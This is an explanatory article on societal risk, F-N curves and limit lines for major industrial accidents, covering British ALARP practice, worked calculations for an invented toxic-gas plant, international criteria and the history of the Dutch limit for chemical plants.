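# Societal risk criteria and F-N curves for accidents that kill many people

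## What societal risk is and why individual risk does not capture it

Societal risk, or group risk, is the risk that a single event kills many people. Regulators use the idea for chemical plants, nuclear reactors, dams and flood defences, where accidents are rare but one could kill hundreds. Engineers estimate how often to expect an accident that kills at least ten people, at least a hundred, or at least a thousand. An F-N curve plots these frequencies (F) against the number of deaths (N), a type of graph that began in reactor safety. A societal risk criterion is a limit that a regulator sets on the curve.

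A limit on societal risk usually accompanies a limit on individual risk, the yearly probability that a hazard kills one particular person. The individual limit is not enough on its own because a hazard can pose little danger to each person and still be able to kill many people in one accident.

### Hazard, frequency and probability

Much of the vocabulary comes from publications by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work in Britain. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) defines a hazard as the potential for harm arising from a property of a thing, and a risk as the chance that the hazard will harm someone or something of value in a stated way. A flammable liquid in a tank is a hazard, and the chance that it explodes this year and kills somebody is a risk. The owner can lower that risk by keeping less of the liquid, switching to a safer one or building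 a better tank.

A frequency is a number of events per year, while a probability is a number between 0 and 1. The vertical axis of an F-N graph shows frequencies; *Societal fatality risk levels*, a page of course notes from Charles Sturt University, describes the scale as events per year. The difference matters for common accidents, because a frequency of three per year cannot be a probability. For a rare accident the two are almost equal, so one with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year has a probability of almost exactly 1 in 10,000 of happening in any given year. It could still happen tomorrow, and a country with a thousand plants that each have this accident frequency should expect one such accident every ten years on average.

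### What individual risk measures

For a single kind of accident, TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of a Dutch engineering textbook, gives individual risk as a product:

individual risk = probability of the accident per year × probability of death if it happens

If a tank fails once in 10,000 years and the failure would kill a person at a given spot one time in ten, the individual risk at that spot is 1 in 100,000 per year. Where several accidents are possible, the analyst adds up their risks. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) explains how to estimate these figures from the failure rates of components, the reliability of the operators, the amount of gas or radioactivity that would escape, the weather, and whether the person is indoors.

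Individual risk is usually calculated for a hypothetical person. Dutch policy on industrial hazards assumes an unprotected person who never leaves the spot, so the risk is a property of the place, and planners can map it as contours around a plant.

According to TU Delft, individual risk is limited for reasons of equity, so that nobody bears a disproportionate share of the danger involved in supplying others with chlorine or electricity. But an individual risk figure does not show how many people are at the same location.

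### Two plants with the same individual risk

Suppose two plants store the same toxic gas in identical tanks. At each, a large release happens once in 100,000 years and kills everyone within half a kilometre. The first plant is in open country, with one farmhouse inside that radius and a family of five who are always at home. The second is next to a stadium where a caretaker's family of five lives and 5,000 spectators are present for 2% of the year, about 175 hours.

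The worst accident at the first plant kills five people, and the worst at the second kills 5,005. Individual risk does not show this difference. The most exposed people at both plants face a risk of 1 in 100,000 per year, and a spectator who attends every match faces 1 in 5 million. An inspector with only these figures would rank the plants as equals and have no reason to worry about the crowd.

*Risk Criteria* (Lewis, 2007), a paper by a safety consultant to the oil and chemical industries, makes the same point with a drawing of two sites that differ only in the number of people around them. HSE met the problem in planning cases, such as a supermarket on a site where a resident would have a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of receiving a dangerous dose of gas. Each shopper's risk is tiny because visits are brief, but the building is full of people, so a major accident would be a disaster. HSE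 worked around this with a table that gave 100 people in a shop or pub at peak time, or 25 in a hotel, the same weight as ten houses.

Expected deaths per year, the sum over all accidents of frequency times deaths, partly capture societal risk. They come to 0.00005 at the farmhouse and 0.00105 at the stadium, a ratio of 21. They are a sufficient measure in an example from TU Delft, where a car has a technical fault that kills with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per year. With 1,000 such cars on the road, the fault kills one person per century on average; with 10 million, it kills 100 people a year, though each driver's risk is the same. But those 100 deaths occur in separate crashes, and societal risk in the strict sense concerns many deaths in one event. A system that kills one person every 100 years and a system that kills 100 people every 10,000 years both have 0.01 expected deaths per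 year, but an F-N curve distinguishes them.

In 1988 HSE argued that regulators should distinguish large accidents from scattered deaths because large accidents raise questions of responsibility and public accountability that scattered deaths do not, and because they bring other losses too. Chernobyl, besides killing people, caused serious local disruption, deprived the country of a power plant and spread fear well beyond its borders. HSE also tells its inspectors that judgements about precautions should reflect societal risk because society has a greater aversion to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. It gives no argument for this, and both whether people have this preference and whether a regulator should act on it are open to dispute.

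A societal risk limit does not replace an individual one either. In TU Delft's worked example for Dutch flood defences, the individual limit is stricter for small polders where a flood would kill fewer than ten people, and the societal limit is stricter where a flood would kill many.

### Reading an F-N graph

On an F-N curve, the horizontal axis shows N, a number of deaths, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. HSE's account of the historical record gives F = 0.25 at N = 100 for chemical accidents worldwide, which means that about once every four years a chemical accident kills at least 100 people. For air crashes in Britain alone, the estimate is F = 0.001 at N = 500, which means that crashes killing 500 or more people have a frequency of one in a thousand years.

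An F-N curve plots the frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. An accident that kills 1,500 people therefore counts at every value of N up to 1,500, and the curve never rises as N grows. Its value at N = 1 is the frequency of all fatal accidents. The frequency of accidents that kill 100 to 999 people is the value at 100 minus the value at 1,000. Lewis lists this cumulative form as a drawback of the graph because people who are not risk specialists find it hard to interpret.

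Both axes are logarithmic, so each division multiplies the value by ten. Lewis's illustrative graph runs from 1 death to 10,000 and from one event in ten years to one in a billion years. On an ordinary scale, nearly all of that range would be too close to the axis to read. On a logarithmic scale, however, small gaps represent large differences, and a curve one division above a limit is ten times too high.

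On such a graph, the curve for the stadium plant has two steps. It stays level at 1 in 100,000 from N = 1 to N = 5, then drops to 1 in 5 million and stays level until it ends at N = 5,005. The curve for the farmhouse plant has only the first step.

### Three bands and ALARP

A limit line on the graph slopes down to the right because the allowed frequency falls as some power of N. British practice uses two lines, which divide the graph into three bands. The same bands apply to individual risk, but two numbers separate them instead of two lines.

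A risk above the upper boundary is intolerable, or "unacceptable" in HSE's later wording. The operator must make the activity safer or stop it, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue. For individual risk, HSE suggests a boundary of 1 in 1,000 per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 per year for members of the public who bear the risk in the wider interest of society. HSE admits that these limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly risk of death was 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying and 1 in 21,438 in construction.

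A risk in the middle band is tolerable, which does not mean acceptable. HSE defines a tolerable risk as one that people are willing to live with in return for certain benefits, provided they are confident that it is properly controlled. They do not regard the risk as negligible, and they expect the operator to keep it under review and reduce it further where possible.

A risk below the lower boundary is broadly acceptable. For individual risk, HSE sets this boundary at one in a million per year. It compares this with the background risk of death from all causes, which is about 1 in 100 per year averaged over a lifetime. The regulator normally asks for no further action on risks below the boundary, but the legal duty to take reasonably practicable precautions still applies.

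Risks in the middle band must be made "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This rule rests on a 1949 case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. As HSE summarises the judgment, the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it (money, time or trouble), and may leave out a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE treats this as a deliberate bias towards safety that should grow with the risk, but it has never set a formula for "gross". A company may not plead that it cannot afford a measure. Even when a risk is in the middle band, the operator must search for further measures and adopt every one that passes the test. Lewis warns that people often wrongly assume such a risk is already ALARP.

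The framework dates from 1988 and is still in use. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) treats the tolerability of risk as central to its decisions. In June 2025 HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, but said it had no intention of changing the tolerability framework's principles.

### Limits that bind and values that guide

The same number can be a binding limit under one regulator and a guide value under another. An operator who exceeds a limit has to change something or stop. A guide value is a point of comparison, and an authority may depart from it if it gives reasons. The Netherlands uses both. For new homes and schools near a hazardous plant, TU Delft reports a limit on individual risk of one in a million per year. The Dutch line for societal risk is a guide value. An authority that lets a plant exceed it must justify the decision, and must justify accepting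 the risk even when the plant stays below it.

British practice also mixes binding limits and guides. The legal caps on nuclear workers' radiation doses are binding. In the 1992 revision of its nuclear document, HSE kept 1 in 10,000 per year as the highest risk that any large plant should impose on a member of the public. It added a benchmark ten times stricter for new nuclear stations, which older ones did not necessarily have to meet. HSE wrote in 2001 that its tolerability boundaries are "merely guidelines to be interpreted with commonsense". An inspector may therefore use a line that looks like a limit on the graph as a guide.

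There is less agreement on limits for societal risk than on limits for individual risk. Lewis found that industry around the world broadly accepted the same maximum levels of individual risk, while regulators' upper limit lines for societal risk spanned a factor of more than 100. DNV, a company that advises industry on risk, writes in its short article *Risk criteria* (2017) that the values represent an organisation's own judgement, which technical advice can guide but not determine.

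### Counting deaths instead of money

In 1988 HSE described how a regulator could in principle do without limit lines on a graph. The regulator would add up all the harm from a large accident, including the deaths (with extra weight for many at once), the lost plant and land, and the shock to political life, and multiply it by the accident's probability. It would do the same for smaller accidents and compare the total, which HSE called the "detriment", with the benefits of nuclear power or with the detriment of fossil fuels. This calculation requires a money value for a human life. It also requires agreed ways of valuing the other harms, which HSE concluded did not exist. HSE instead used a simpler measure, the approximate chance per year of an accident at a given plant that would kill about a given number of people. Limit lines apply to this measure, which leaves out injuries and abandoned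 land. ALARP still requires weighing cost against lives for every risk below the upper line.

The same choice arises for AI. Developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger set safeguards, and seldom on frequencies of deaths. It is unclear whether a regulator could set a limit for AI catastrophe in deaths and frequencies alone, without putting a money value on each death. That depends on whether anyone can estimate the frequencies, and on whether the limit would imply a money value anyway.

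## How an F-N curve and its limit line are calculated

An F-N curve is calculated from a list of accident scenarios. For each one, an analyst estimates how often it will happen and how many people it will kill, and the curve is a running total of the frequencies. This section uses the example of an invented plant that stores a toxic gas outside a small town. Its frequencies are written in powers of ten, as is usual in this field, so 10⁻⁵ per year means 1 in 100,000 per year, and 2 × 10⁻⁷ means 2 in 10 million.

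### From scenarios to a curve

A scenario has to be more specific than "the tank bursts", because the same burst can kill nobody or hundreds of people depending on the weather. Suppose the tank bursts with a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year. The wind blows towards the town one time in ten, and on one in five of those occasions it is a still night, when the gas stays thick and close to the ground. The frequency of a burst that sends thick gas into the town is then

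5 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 × 0.2 = 10⁻⁷ per year

and the analyst estimates that it would kill 200 people. On the other four occasions in five the gas thins out faster and kills 60, with a frequency of 4 × 10⁻⁷ per year. When the wind blows elsewhere, the cloud crosses empty fields and kills nobody, so those cases drop out.

Analysts calculate most frequencies for rare accidents by multiplying the probabilities of the events that lead to them. For a flammable cargo, Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020), a survey for the US railway regulator, describes multiplying the probability of an accident by the probability that it causes a release and the probability that the release ignites.

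Analysts estimate the number of deaths by modelling how gas, heat or blast spreads and counting the people in its path. For toxic gases, they use a function that converts a dose into the share of exposed people who die. According to *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* (Duijm, 2009), a review for the Danish environmental authorities, these functions rest mainly on animal tests. Countries differ on whom they count. Flanders leaves out the plant's own employees but includes people who work at neighbouring firms.

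The invented plant has five fatal scenarios:

| Scenario | Deaths (n) | Frequency per year (f) | Frequency of n or more deaths (F) | f × n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank bursts, wind towards town, still night | 200 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Tank bursts, wind towards town, other weather | 60 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Fire sends toxic smoke over a workshop | 20 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
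| Pipe breaks, gas reaches the nearest houses | 5 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Hose fails while a lorry unloads | 1 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Total | | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | | 3.44 × 10⁻⁴ |

To fill in the F column, the analyst sorts the scenarios from most deaths to fewest and keeps a running total of their frequencies. Only the still-night burst kills 200 people, so F(200) is 10⁻⁷. Both bursts kill at least 60, so F(60) is the sum of their frequencies, 5 × 10⁻⁷. F(1) is the frequency of any fatal accident, once in 5,000 years.

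On the graph these numbers form a staircase. The curve is at 2 × 10⁻⁴ for N = 1, at 2 × 10⁻⁵ from 2 to 5 deaths, at 2 × 10⁻⁶ from 6 to 20, at 5 × 10⁻⁷ from 21 to 60 and at 10⁻⁷ from 61 to 200, where it ends. Each step represents one scenario. A real analysis combines many releases with many wind directions and weather types, so the steps become so small that the curve looks smooth.

The last column gives the expected deaths per year, 3.44 × 10⁻⁴, or about one death every 2,900 years. More than half of this comes from the failed hose, which never kills more than one person. The two tank bursts contribute 13%.

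The analyst can get the same total from the curve alone, by adding up F(n) for every whole number n from 1 to the largest accident:

(1 × 2 × 10⁻⁴) + (4 × 2 × 10⁻⁵) + (15 × 2 × 10⁻⁶) + (40 × 5 × 10⁻⁷) + (140 × 10⁻⁷) = 3.44 × 10⁻⁴

This works because F(1) through F(5) all include an accident that kills five people, so the sum adds that accident's frequency five times, once for each death. In general, ΣF(n) = Σ n × f(n). On linear axes, the sum is the area under the staircase. On logarithmic axes, the area does not equal the sum, and the long tail on the right can seem to contribute more to the total than it does.

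Duijm describes another way to calculate the same quantity from a map. The analyst multiplies the individual risk at each spot around the plant by the number of people there, allows for the protection that buildings give, and adds up the results.

### Curves from records and curves from models

For some hazards, the frequencies come directly from accident records. An analyst counts the accidents that killed at least N people and divides by the number of years. Twelve accidents with ten or more deaths in 40 years give F(10) = 0.3 per year. Sandia gives air travel as an example of a hazard with enough data, because the United States has tens of thousands of flights a day, which allows a precise estimate of how often aircraft crash.

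Records are a poor guide to the largest accidents. The right-hand end of a historical curve is based on one or two disasters, and the curve stops at the worst one so far. Records also cannot show that a single plant meets the very low frequency limits that regulators set. If a thousand similar plants ran for 50 years without an accident that killed ten or more people, those 50,000 plant-years would rule out, with 95% confidence, only frequencies above about 6 × 10⁻⁵ per plant per year. The Dutch limit for accidents with ten or more deaths is 10⁻⁵ per year, one-sixth of that frequency.

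Historical curves also tend to cover many plants, while a modelled curve usually covers one. HSE's estimate of one chemical accident with at least 100 deaths every four years, for example, is for all the chemical works in the world. To compare the two kinds of curve, an analyst has to divide the historical frequency by the number of plants and assume that the modelled plant resembles the others.

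Analysts use models where accident records run out, but the models still need inputs. According to Sandia, analysts of hydrogen filling stations had no failure data for the equipment, so they took leak rates from the oil and gas industry and updated them statistically with the available hydrogen data. Where no comparable industry exists, analysts ask experts for a range of values, and these inputs tend to be the most uncertain. A modelled curve can include accidents that have never happened, but if analysts overlook a possible accident, the curve is too low at every N up to the number of people that accident would kill.

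### F-N charts and f-N charts

An f-N chart, with a small f, shows each scenario's own frequency without adding the others. The invented plant would appear as five separate points, taken from the f column of the table. *Tolerability of societal risk criteria*, an article in a journal on hydropower and dams, reports that F-N charts are more common in dam safety, but that the US Bureau of Reclamation chose f-N charts. It uses two examples to show how the choice affects the evaluation of a risk.

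Unlike the result on an F-N chart, the result on an f-N chart can depend on how finely the analyst divides the scenarios. Suppose the limit for 200 deaths is 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per year, as the Dutch formula gives. The still-night burst has a frequency of 10⁻⁷ per year, four times the limit. The analyst then splits it into five variants by hour of the night, which kill between 196 and 204 people and have a frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁸ each. All five points are now below the line, although nothing at the plant has changed. On an F-N chart, F(196) is still 10⁻⁷, so the curve is still above the line.

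Plotting a single point for the whole plant would solve this problem, but the point would lie at 2 × 10⁻⁴ per year and an average of 1.7 deaths, which would not show that an accident there could kill 200 people.

TU Delft notes that risk matrices, which sort accidents into classes of frequency and severity, also generally ignore the combined effect of several scenarios. A regulator can compensate by setting a stricter limit on each scenario. Duijm describes Danish criteria from 1989 that apply to each scenario separately, and estimates that a plant that met them would need about 100 scenarios before it could exceed the Dutch limit, which applies to all scenarios combined.

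### Anchor, slope and cut-offs

Most limit lines have the form

F = C / N^α

The limit line is straight on logarithmic axes, because log F = log C − α × log N. C is the value of F at one death, and the slope exponent α sets how steeply the line falls.

A regulator can set the height of the line by choosing any anchor point. If the allowed frequency at N₀ deaths is F₀, then C = F₀ × N₀^α. The Dutch anchor is 10⁻⁵ per year at ten deaths and the exponent is 2, so C is 10⁻⁵ × 10² = 10⁻³ and the line is 10⁻³/N². The British anchor, covered below, is 1 in 5,000 per year at 50 deaths. A line through that point is 10⁻²/N with exponent 1 and 0.5/N² with exponent 2. The two lines cross at 50 deaths, but the steeper one is 20 times stricter at 1,000 deaths and 50 times more lenient at one death, so the anchor and the slope have to be chosen together.

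C limits F(1), the frequency of accidents at the plant that kill at least one person, and thousands of people may live around it. This is easy to confuse with a limit on individual risk, which applies to the risk to a single person. Duijm argues that C should not be lower than the individual limit, because a plant would then exceed the societal limit before the individual one.

An analyst can check a curve against a limit line with one comparison per scenario, made at the right-hand end of each step. The curve is level along a step while the line keeps falling, so this is where the curve comes closest to the line or rises furthest above it. The invented plant's curve is just below the Dutch line at 20 deaths (2 × 10⁻⁶ against 2.5 × 10⁻⁶), but it is nearly twice the limit at 60 deaths and four times the limit at 200.

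Many limit lines do not cover the whole graph. The Dutch and Flemish lines start at ten deaths, and Flanders relies on its limits on individual risk to protect against smaller accidents. At the other end, Flanders and Hong Kong allow no accidents with more than 1,000 deaths. According to Sandia's survey, this sets the allowed frequency at zero, which is difficult to prove for any plant. For this reason, many criteria let the line continue downwards instead.

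A frequency cut-off can also come from the calculation rather than the limit line. Under the Purple Book, the Dutch manual for these analyses, analysts include a release only if its frequency is above 10⁻⁸ per year and it could kill people outside the site. But at 1,000 deaths, the Dutch line allows only 10⁻⁹ per year. A release with a frequency of 8 × 10⁻⁹ per year that killed 1,000 people in any weather would be at eight times the limit, and an analyst following this rule would leave it out.

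### Where the numbers in the formula come from

Sandia lists several sources for a limit: past accident rates, comparison with risks people already accept, a reference design, cost-benefit analysis and expert judgement. It concludes that no mathematical model can determine whether a calculated level of risk is acceptable.

TU Delft does give a calculation that leads to the Dutch line. It starts from a limit that Dutch advisers on flood defences proposed for the whole country's deaths from one kind of activity:

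E + kσ ≤ 100β

E is the expected number of deaths per year, σ is its standard deviation, and k expresses aversion to large accidents, with a proposed value of 3. The policy factor β is lower for activities that people do not choose and that bring them little benefit, with values of 100 for mountain climbing, 1 for driving a car and 0.01 for living near a factory.

Suppose the country has 1,000 independent plants, each with one possible accident of frequency p that kills N people. The standard deviation for one plant is about N√p, and for all the plants together it is N√(1,000p). For rare, large accidents E is much smaller than σ, so the analyst can ignore it. With β = 0.03 the right-hand side is 3 deaths per year, and the condition becomes

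3 × N√(1,000p) ≤ 3, or p ≤ 10⁻³/N²

This is the Dutch line. The exponent is 2 because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the number of deaths but only with the square root of the frequency. (In the chapter's own numerical example, the standard deviation for a 1-in-10,000 accident with 100 deaths appears as 0.1. It should be 1, and the formula behind the smaller figure would lead to an exponent of 1.)

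The calculation explains the limit line's slope better than its height, C. It gives the Dutch value of C only if β is 0.03, but TU Delft gives a factor of 0.01 for factories, which would make C nine times smaller. C also depends on the number of plants, and would be half the Dutch value if there were 2,000. For flood defences, with 100 protected areas and β = 0.1, the same method gives 0.11/N², a line more than 100 times higher than the one for chemical plants.

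The 1989 Danish study chose an exponent of 2 for the slope, partly because it matched observed accidents and the results of risk analyses. Duijm accepts that there are reasons to be stricter with large accidents but finds no specific argument for an exponent of 2.

### How many expected deaths a line allows

Engineers usually call a line with α = 1 risk neutral and a line with α = 2 risk averse. The terms make sense for a plant with only one possible accident. If that accident lies exactly on the line, its expected deaths per year are

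N × C/N^α = C × N^(1−α)

With α = 1, an accident on the line 10⁻²/N causes an expected 0.01 deaths per year, whatever its size. With α = 2, an accident with ten times the deaths must be a hundred times rarer, so its expected deaths per year are ten times lower. A later section examines the reasons for this aversion to large accidents.

Sources do not all use "aversion" in the same way. Sandia reports that the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, recommends an exponent of 1 in its guidelines to reflect aversion.

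Real plants have many scenarios, and a curve can touch the line at more than one point. Høj, in *F-N Criterion lines*, a set of slides by a consulting engineer, works out the extreme case for the line 10⁻²/N. A curve that touches it at every whole number up to 1,000 has

0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) = 0.075

expected deaths per year, which is 7.5 times as many as a plant with a single scenario on the line. Both plants just meet the criterion. (Whether this makes limit lines inconsistent is the subject of a later section.)

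The same sum for the Dutch formula is 10⁻³ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which approaches 10⁻³ × π²/6, or about 1.64 × 10⁻³ expected deaths per year (one death in about 600 years). The table gives the allowed expected deaths per year for a single scenario on the limit line and for a full curve that follows the line everywhere.

| Line | One scenario, 1 death | One scenario, 10 deaths | One scenario, 100 deaths | One scenario, 1,000 deaths | Full curve up to 1,000 deaths |
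|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻²/N | 10⁻² | 10⁻² | 10⁻² | 10⁻² | 7.5 × 10⁻² |
| 10⁻³/N | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 7.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻³/N² | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.64 × 10⁻³ |

The two slopes also distribute the allowed deaths differently. On a full curve with α = 1, accidents with 1 to 9 deaths, 10 to 99 deaths and 100 to 999 deaths contribute roughly equal shares of the total. Each tenfold increase in the size of the largest accident adds about the same amount again, so the total has no upper bound unless the regulator sets a cut-off. For 10⁻²/N, the total grows from 0.075 with a cut-off at 1,000 deaths to 0.144 with a cut-off at a million.

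With α = 2, accidents with fewer than ten deaths account for 88% of the total expected deaths, and accidents with 100 or more for about 1%. The Dutch line starts at ten deaths, so it allows the accidents it covers to contribute at most about 2 × 10⁻⁴ expected deaths per year at one plant.

### How far criteria differ between countries

The table gives the upper limit lines that Sandia and Duijm report for several countries, and the frequency each line allows at three accident sizes. NFPA 59A is an American standard for plants that handle liquefied natural gas (LNG).

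| Criterion | What the line applies to | Upper line | 10 or more deaths | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, transport of dangerous goods | Communities near a road, railway or port | 10⁻¹/N | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Hong Kong | One hazardous installation | 10⁻³/N | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
| United States, NFPA 59A | One LNG plant | 10⁻³/N | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
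| Denmark, 1989 recommendation | One plant | 10⁻²/N² | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Flanders | One plant | 10⁻²/N² | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Netherlands, transport | One kilometre of route | 10⁻²/N² | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Netherlands, plants | One plant | 10⁻³/N² | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Switzerland | One plant or 100 metres of road tunnel | 10⁻³/N² | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ |

The limits for a single plant differ by a factor of 10 at ten deaths and by a factor of 1,000 at 1,000 deaths. The difference grows because some lines fall in proportion to 1/N and others to 1/N². At 100 deaths, the British transport line is 10,000 times higher than the Dutch line for plants, partly because the British line covers all the traffic past a community instead of one site.

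The invented plant would pass in Hong Kong, the United States and Flanders and fail in the Netherlands and Switzerland. Besides its upper line, NFPA 59A has a lower line of 10⁻⁵/N. The plant's curve is above the lower line at every step, so its operator would still have to show that the risk is ALARP.

France uses a matrix instead of a limit line. Its frequency and severity classes mostly differ by factors of ten, so Duijm could read the matrix as an F-N graph. The boundary of the zone that needs no further conditions falls with an exponent of 2. The boundary of the forbidden zone falls with an exponent of 1 for smaller accidents and 2 for the largest.

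What a limit line applies to can matter as much as its height. The Dutch transport line applies to one kilometre of route, and analysts check only the kilometre with the highest risk. A route with a hundred equally dangerous kilometres therefore gets the same result as a route with one, though its accidents are a hundred times more frequent. Averaging the risk over the route's length has a similar effect, since a long route then looks safer than a short one with the same total risk. Sandia therefore recommended that the American regulator apply one limit to a gas shipment's entire journey, from loading to unloading. It took the limit's values from NFPA 59A, partly because they were in the middle of the international range.

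### When several teams assess the same plant

The reliability of a comparison with a limit line depends on the accuracy of the F-N curve, and two competent teams can produce very different curves for the same plant. In the ASSURANCE project, an EU benchmark, several teams of analysts assessed the same chemical plant. Duijm cites the project's final report, *Assessment of uncertainties in risk analysis of chemical establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002), for the finding that estimates of the frequency of rare accidents commonly differ by a factor of 100 between teams because the teams use different data sources. The models of how gas, fire and blast spread also gave widely different results.

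This spread is separate from the uncertainty that a risk analysis is meant to describe, such as when an accident happens and which way the wind blows. The frequencies already include that randomness. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues point out in *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses* that carrying out the analysis adds its own uncertainties.

A 100-fold difference between frequency estimates is enough to change whether the invented plant meets the limit. Suppose one team estimates the frequency of the still-night burst at 10⁻⁸ per year and another estimates it at 10⁻⁶. At 200 deaths, the Dutch limit is 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per year and the Flemish limit is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. The lower estimate meets both limits, while the higher one is 40 times the Dutch limit and four times the Flemish limit. At 100 deaths, the Hong Kong and Dutch limits also differ by a factor of 100.

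Some governments have responded by using qualitative methods, which avoid exact frequencies for rare accidents. In Britain, HSE has done the calculations itself, so that the same experts apply the same methods and data to every site. The Netherlands standardised the analysis, and since January 2008 it has required companies to use a particular software package. According to Duijm, the Dutch consider it more important for results to be comparable than correct in absolute terms. But the standard method uses generic failure rates, so a company that installs extra safety equipment gets the same calculated risk as one that does not. The calculation therefore gives companies no incentive to improve.

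## The Dutch limit for chemical plants

The Dutch line for chemical plants, 10⁻³/N² per year, allows accidents with ten or more deaths at a frequency of up to 10⁻⁵ per year, a hundred or more at up to 10⁻⁷ and a thousand or more at up to 10⁻⁹. The government drew it up for filling stations that sold liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) and later extended it to chemical plants. The line never had the same legal force as the limit on individual risk, and in January 2024 a new planning law replaced it with zones around hazardous sites.

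### From filling stations to a national line

Dutch policy on industrial accidents grew out of a series of explosions in the 1970s. In 1974 a chemical plant at Flixborough in England, partly owned by a Dutch company, exploded, killing 28 people. The company insisted that this could not happen in the Netherlands, but soon afterwards an explosion at its home plant in Beek killed 14. This account comes from *Third-Party Risk Policies in the Netherlands* (Ale, 2023), a history by an engineer who worked on the policy from its early stages.

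The Rijnmond Authority was the regional government for the harbour area west of Rotterdam, where two million people lived next to a third of Europe's refinery capacity. In the late 1970s it commissioned a risk analysis of six installations, modelled on a British study of the industrial area at Canvey Island. The analysts showed that they could calculate accident frequencies and deaths for chemical plants, but the work was slow and expensive. The environment ministry therefore paid for a computer program, SAFETI. The chemical companies that had taken part in the study refused to contribute, saying they would not help to build weapons for the "enemy". Companies must now use SAFETI for Dutch permit applications.

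LPG turned this research into policy. Oil producers used to burn off the gas for free, but after the 1973 oil crisis they charged for it, and the oil companies looked for customers. Dutch tax on LPG was lower than on petrol, so many filling stations applied for a licence to sell it. Then, in 1978, a road tanker exploded at Los Alfaques in Spain and killed more than 200 people. That year the chief inspector for the environment issued an interim rule that capped the number of people near each LPG station:

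| Distance from the tank or filling point | Houses allowed | Office workers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25 m | none | none |
| 25–50 m | 2 | 10 |
| 50–100 m | 8 | 30 |
| 100–150 m | 15 | 60 |
| More than 150 m | no restriction | no restriction |

The inspector's rule contained no probabilities, but it was already a limit on societal risk because it allowed no more than eight houses. An individual risk limit either permits or forbids homes at a given distance, however many there are.

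Probability became part of the discussion in 1980, when an official advisory council said that a law on LPG should limit both the chance of an accident and the damage it could cause. A cabinet committee on LPG then found that if safety alone decided between alternatives, and one alternative was to forbid the activity, the government might have to forbid it every time. The only way to avoid this was to establish that some remaining risk was acceptable. The government faced this question in 1981 over an American company in Bergen op Zoom, which could survive only if the authorities accepted some risk to its neighbours. They settled the matter with a quantitative risk analysis like those in the Rijnmond study. The committee's chairman asked whether the search for ever safer alternatives could stop at some point, and the committee concluded that it could if the government set general limits.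 In February 1984 ministers sent parliament a memorandum on LPG that contained limits for both individual and societal risk.

The ministry thought it had solved the problem and decided to close the department concerned. It reversed the decision after two disasters in late 1984, an explosion at an LPG depot in Mexico City that killed 544 people and the gas leak in Bhopal that killed more than 3,000. A policy document called *Premises for Risk Management*, which the government presented to parliament in 1989, then set limits for hazardous activities in general. According to Ale, one of its aims was to put into numbers the observation that the public gives much more weight to the size of a major accident than to its probability. A line with an exponent of 2 does this. (The evidence for this public attitude is the subject of a later section.)

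*How safe is safe enough* (Jongejan, 2008), a doctoral thesis on Dutch safety policy, traces how the limit for LPG stations came to cover very different sites. One limit made sense for LPG stations because they resemble one another. The government then applied it to every site under the EU's Seveso Directive on major industrial accidents, including refineries. A former senior official explained that politicians thought it unfeasible to be more lenient with other sites than they had been with LPG stations. The limit for chemical plants therefore rests on a political judgement, not on a study of what safety would cost at a chemical plant.

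### From limit to orientation value

The 1989 document described the numbers as limits, but the government postponed turning them into binding rules. Hardly anyone outside the chemical industry knew how large the actual risks were, so nobody could predict how the limits would affect housing plans and permits.

In 2004, four years after a fireworks depot exploded in a residential part of Enschede and killed 22 people, the External Safety Decree made the individual limit of one in a million per year legally binding. Authorities had to refuse a permit if granting it would put hospitals, schools or more than two houses per hectare inside the contour. Societal risk had only an orientation value, not a hard legal norm, according to *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid omgevingsveiligheid en de Omgevingswet* by the Dutch institute for public safety (NIPV).

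Authorities had to justify any increase in risk, as well as give reasons for accepting a risk above or below the line. If a housing plan raised the frequency of accidents with a hundred deaths from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per year, the new frequency was still ten times below the line, but the authority had to explain why it accepted a tenfold rise. Jongejan observes that this "stand-still" principle was often stricter than the line itself.

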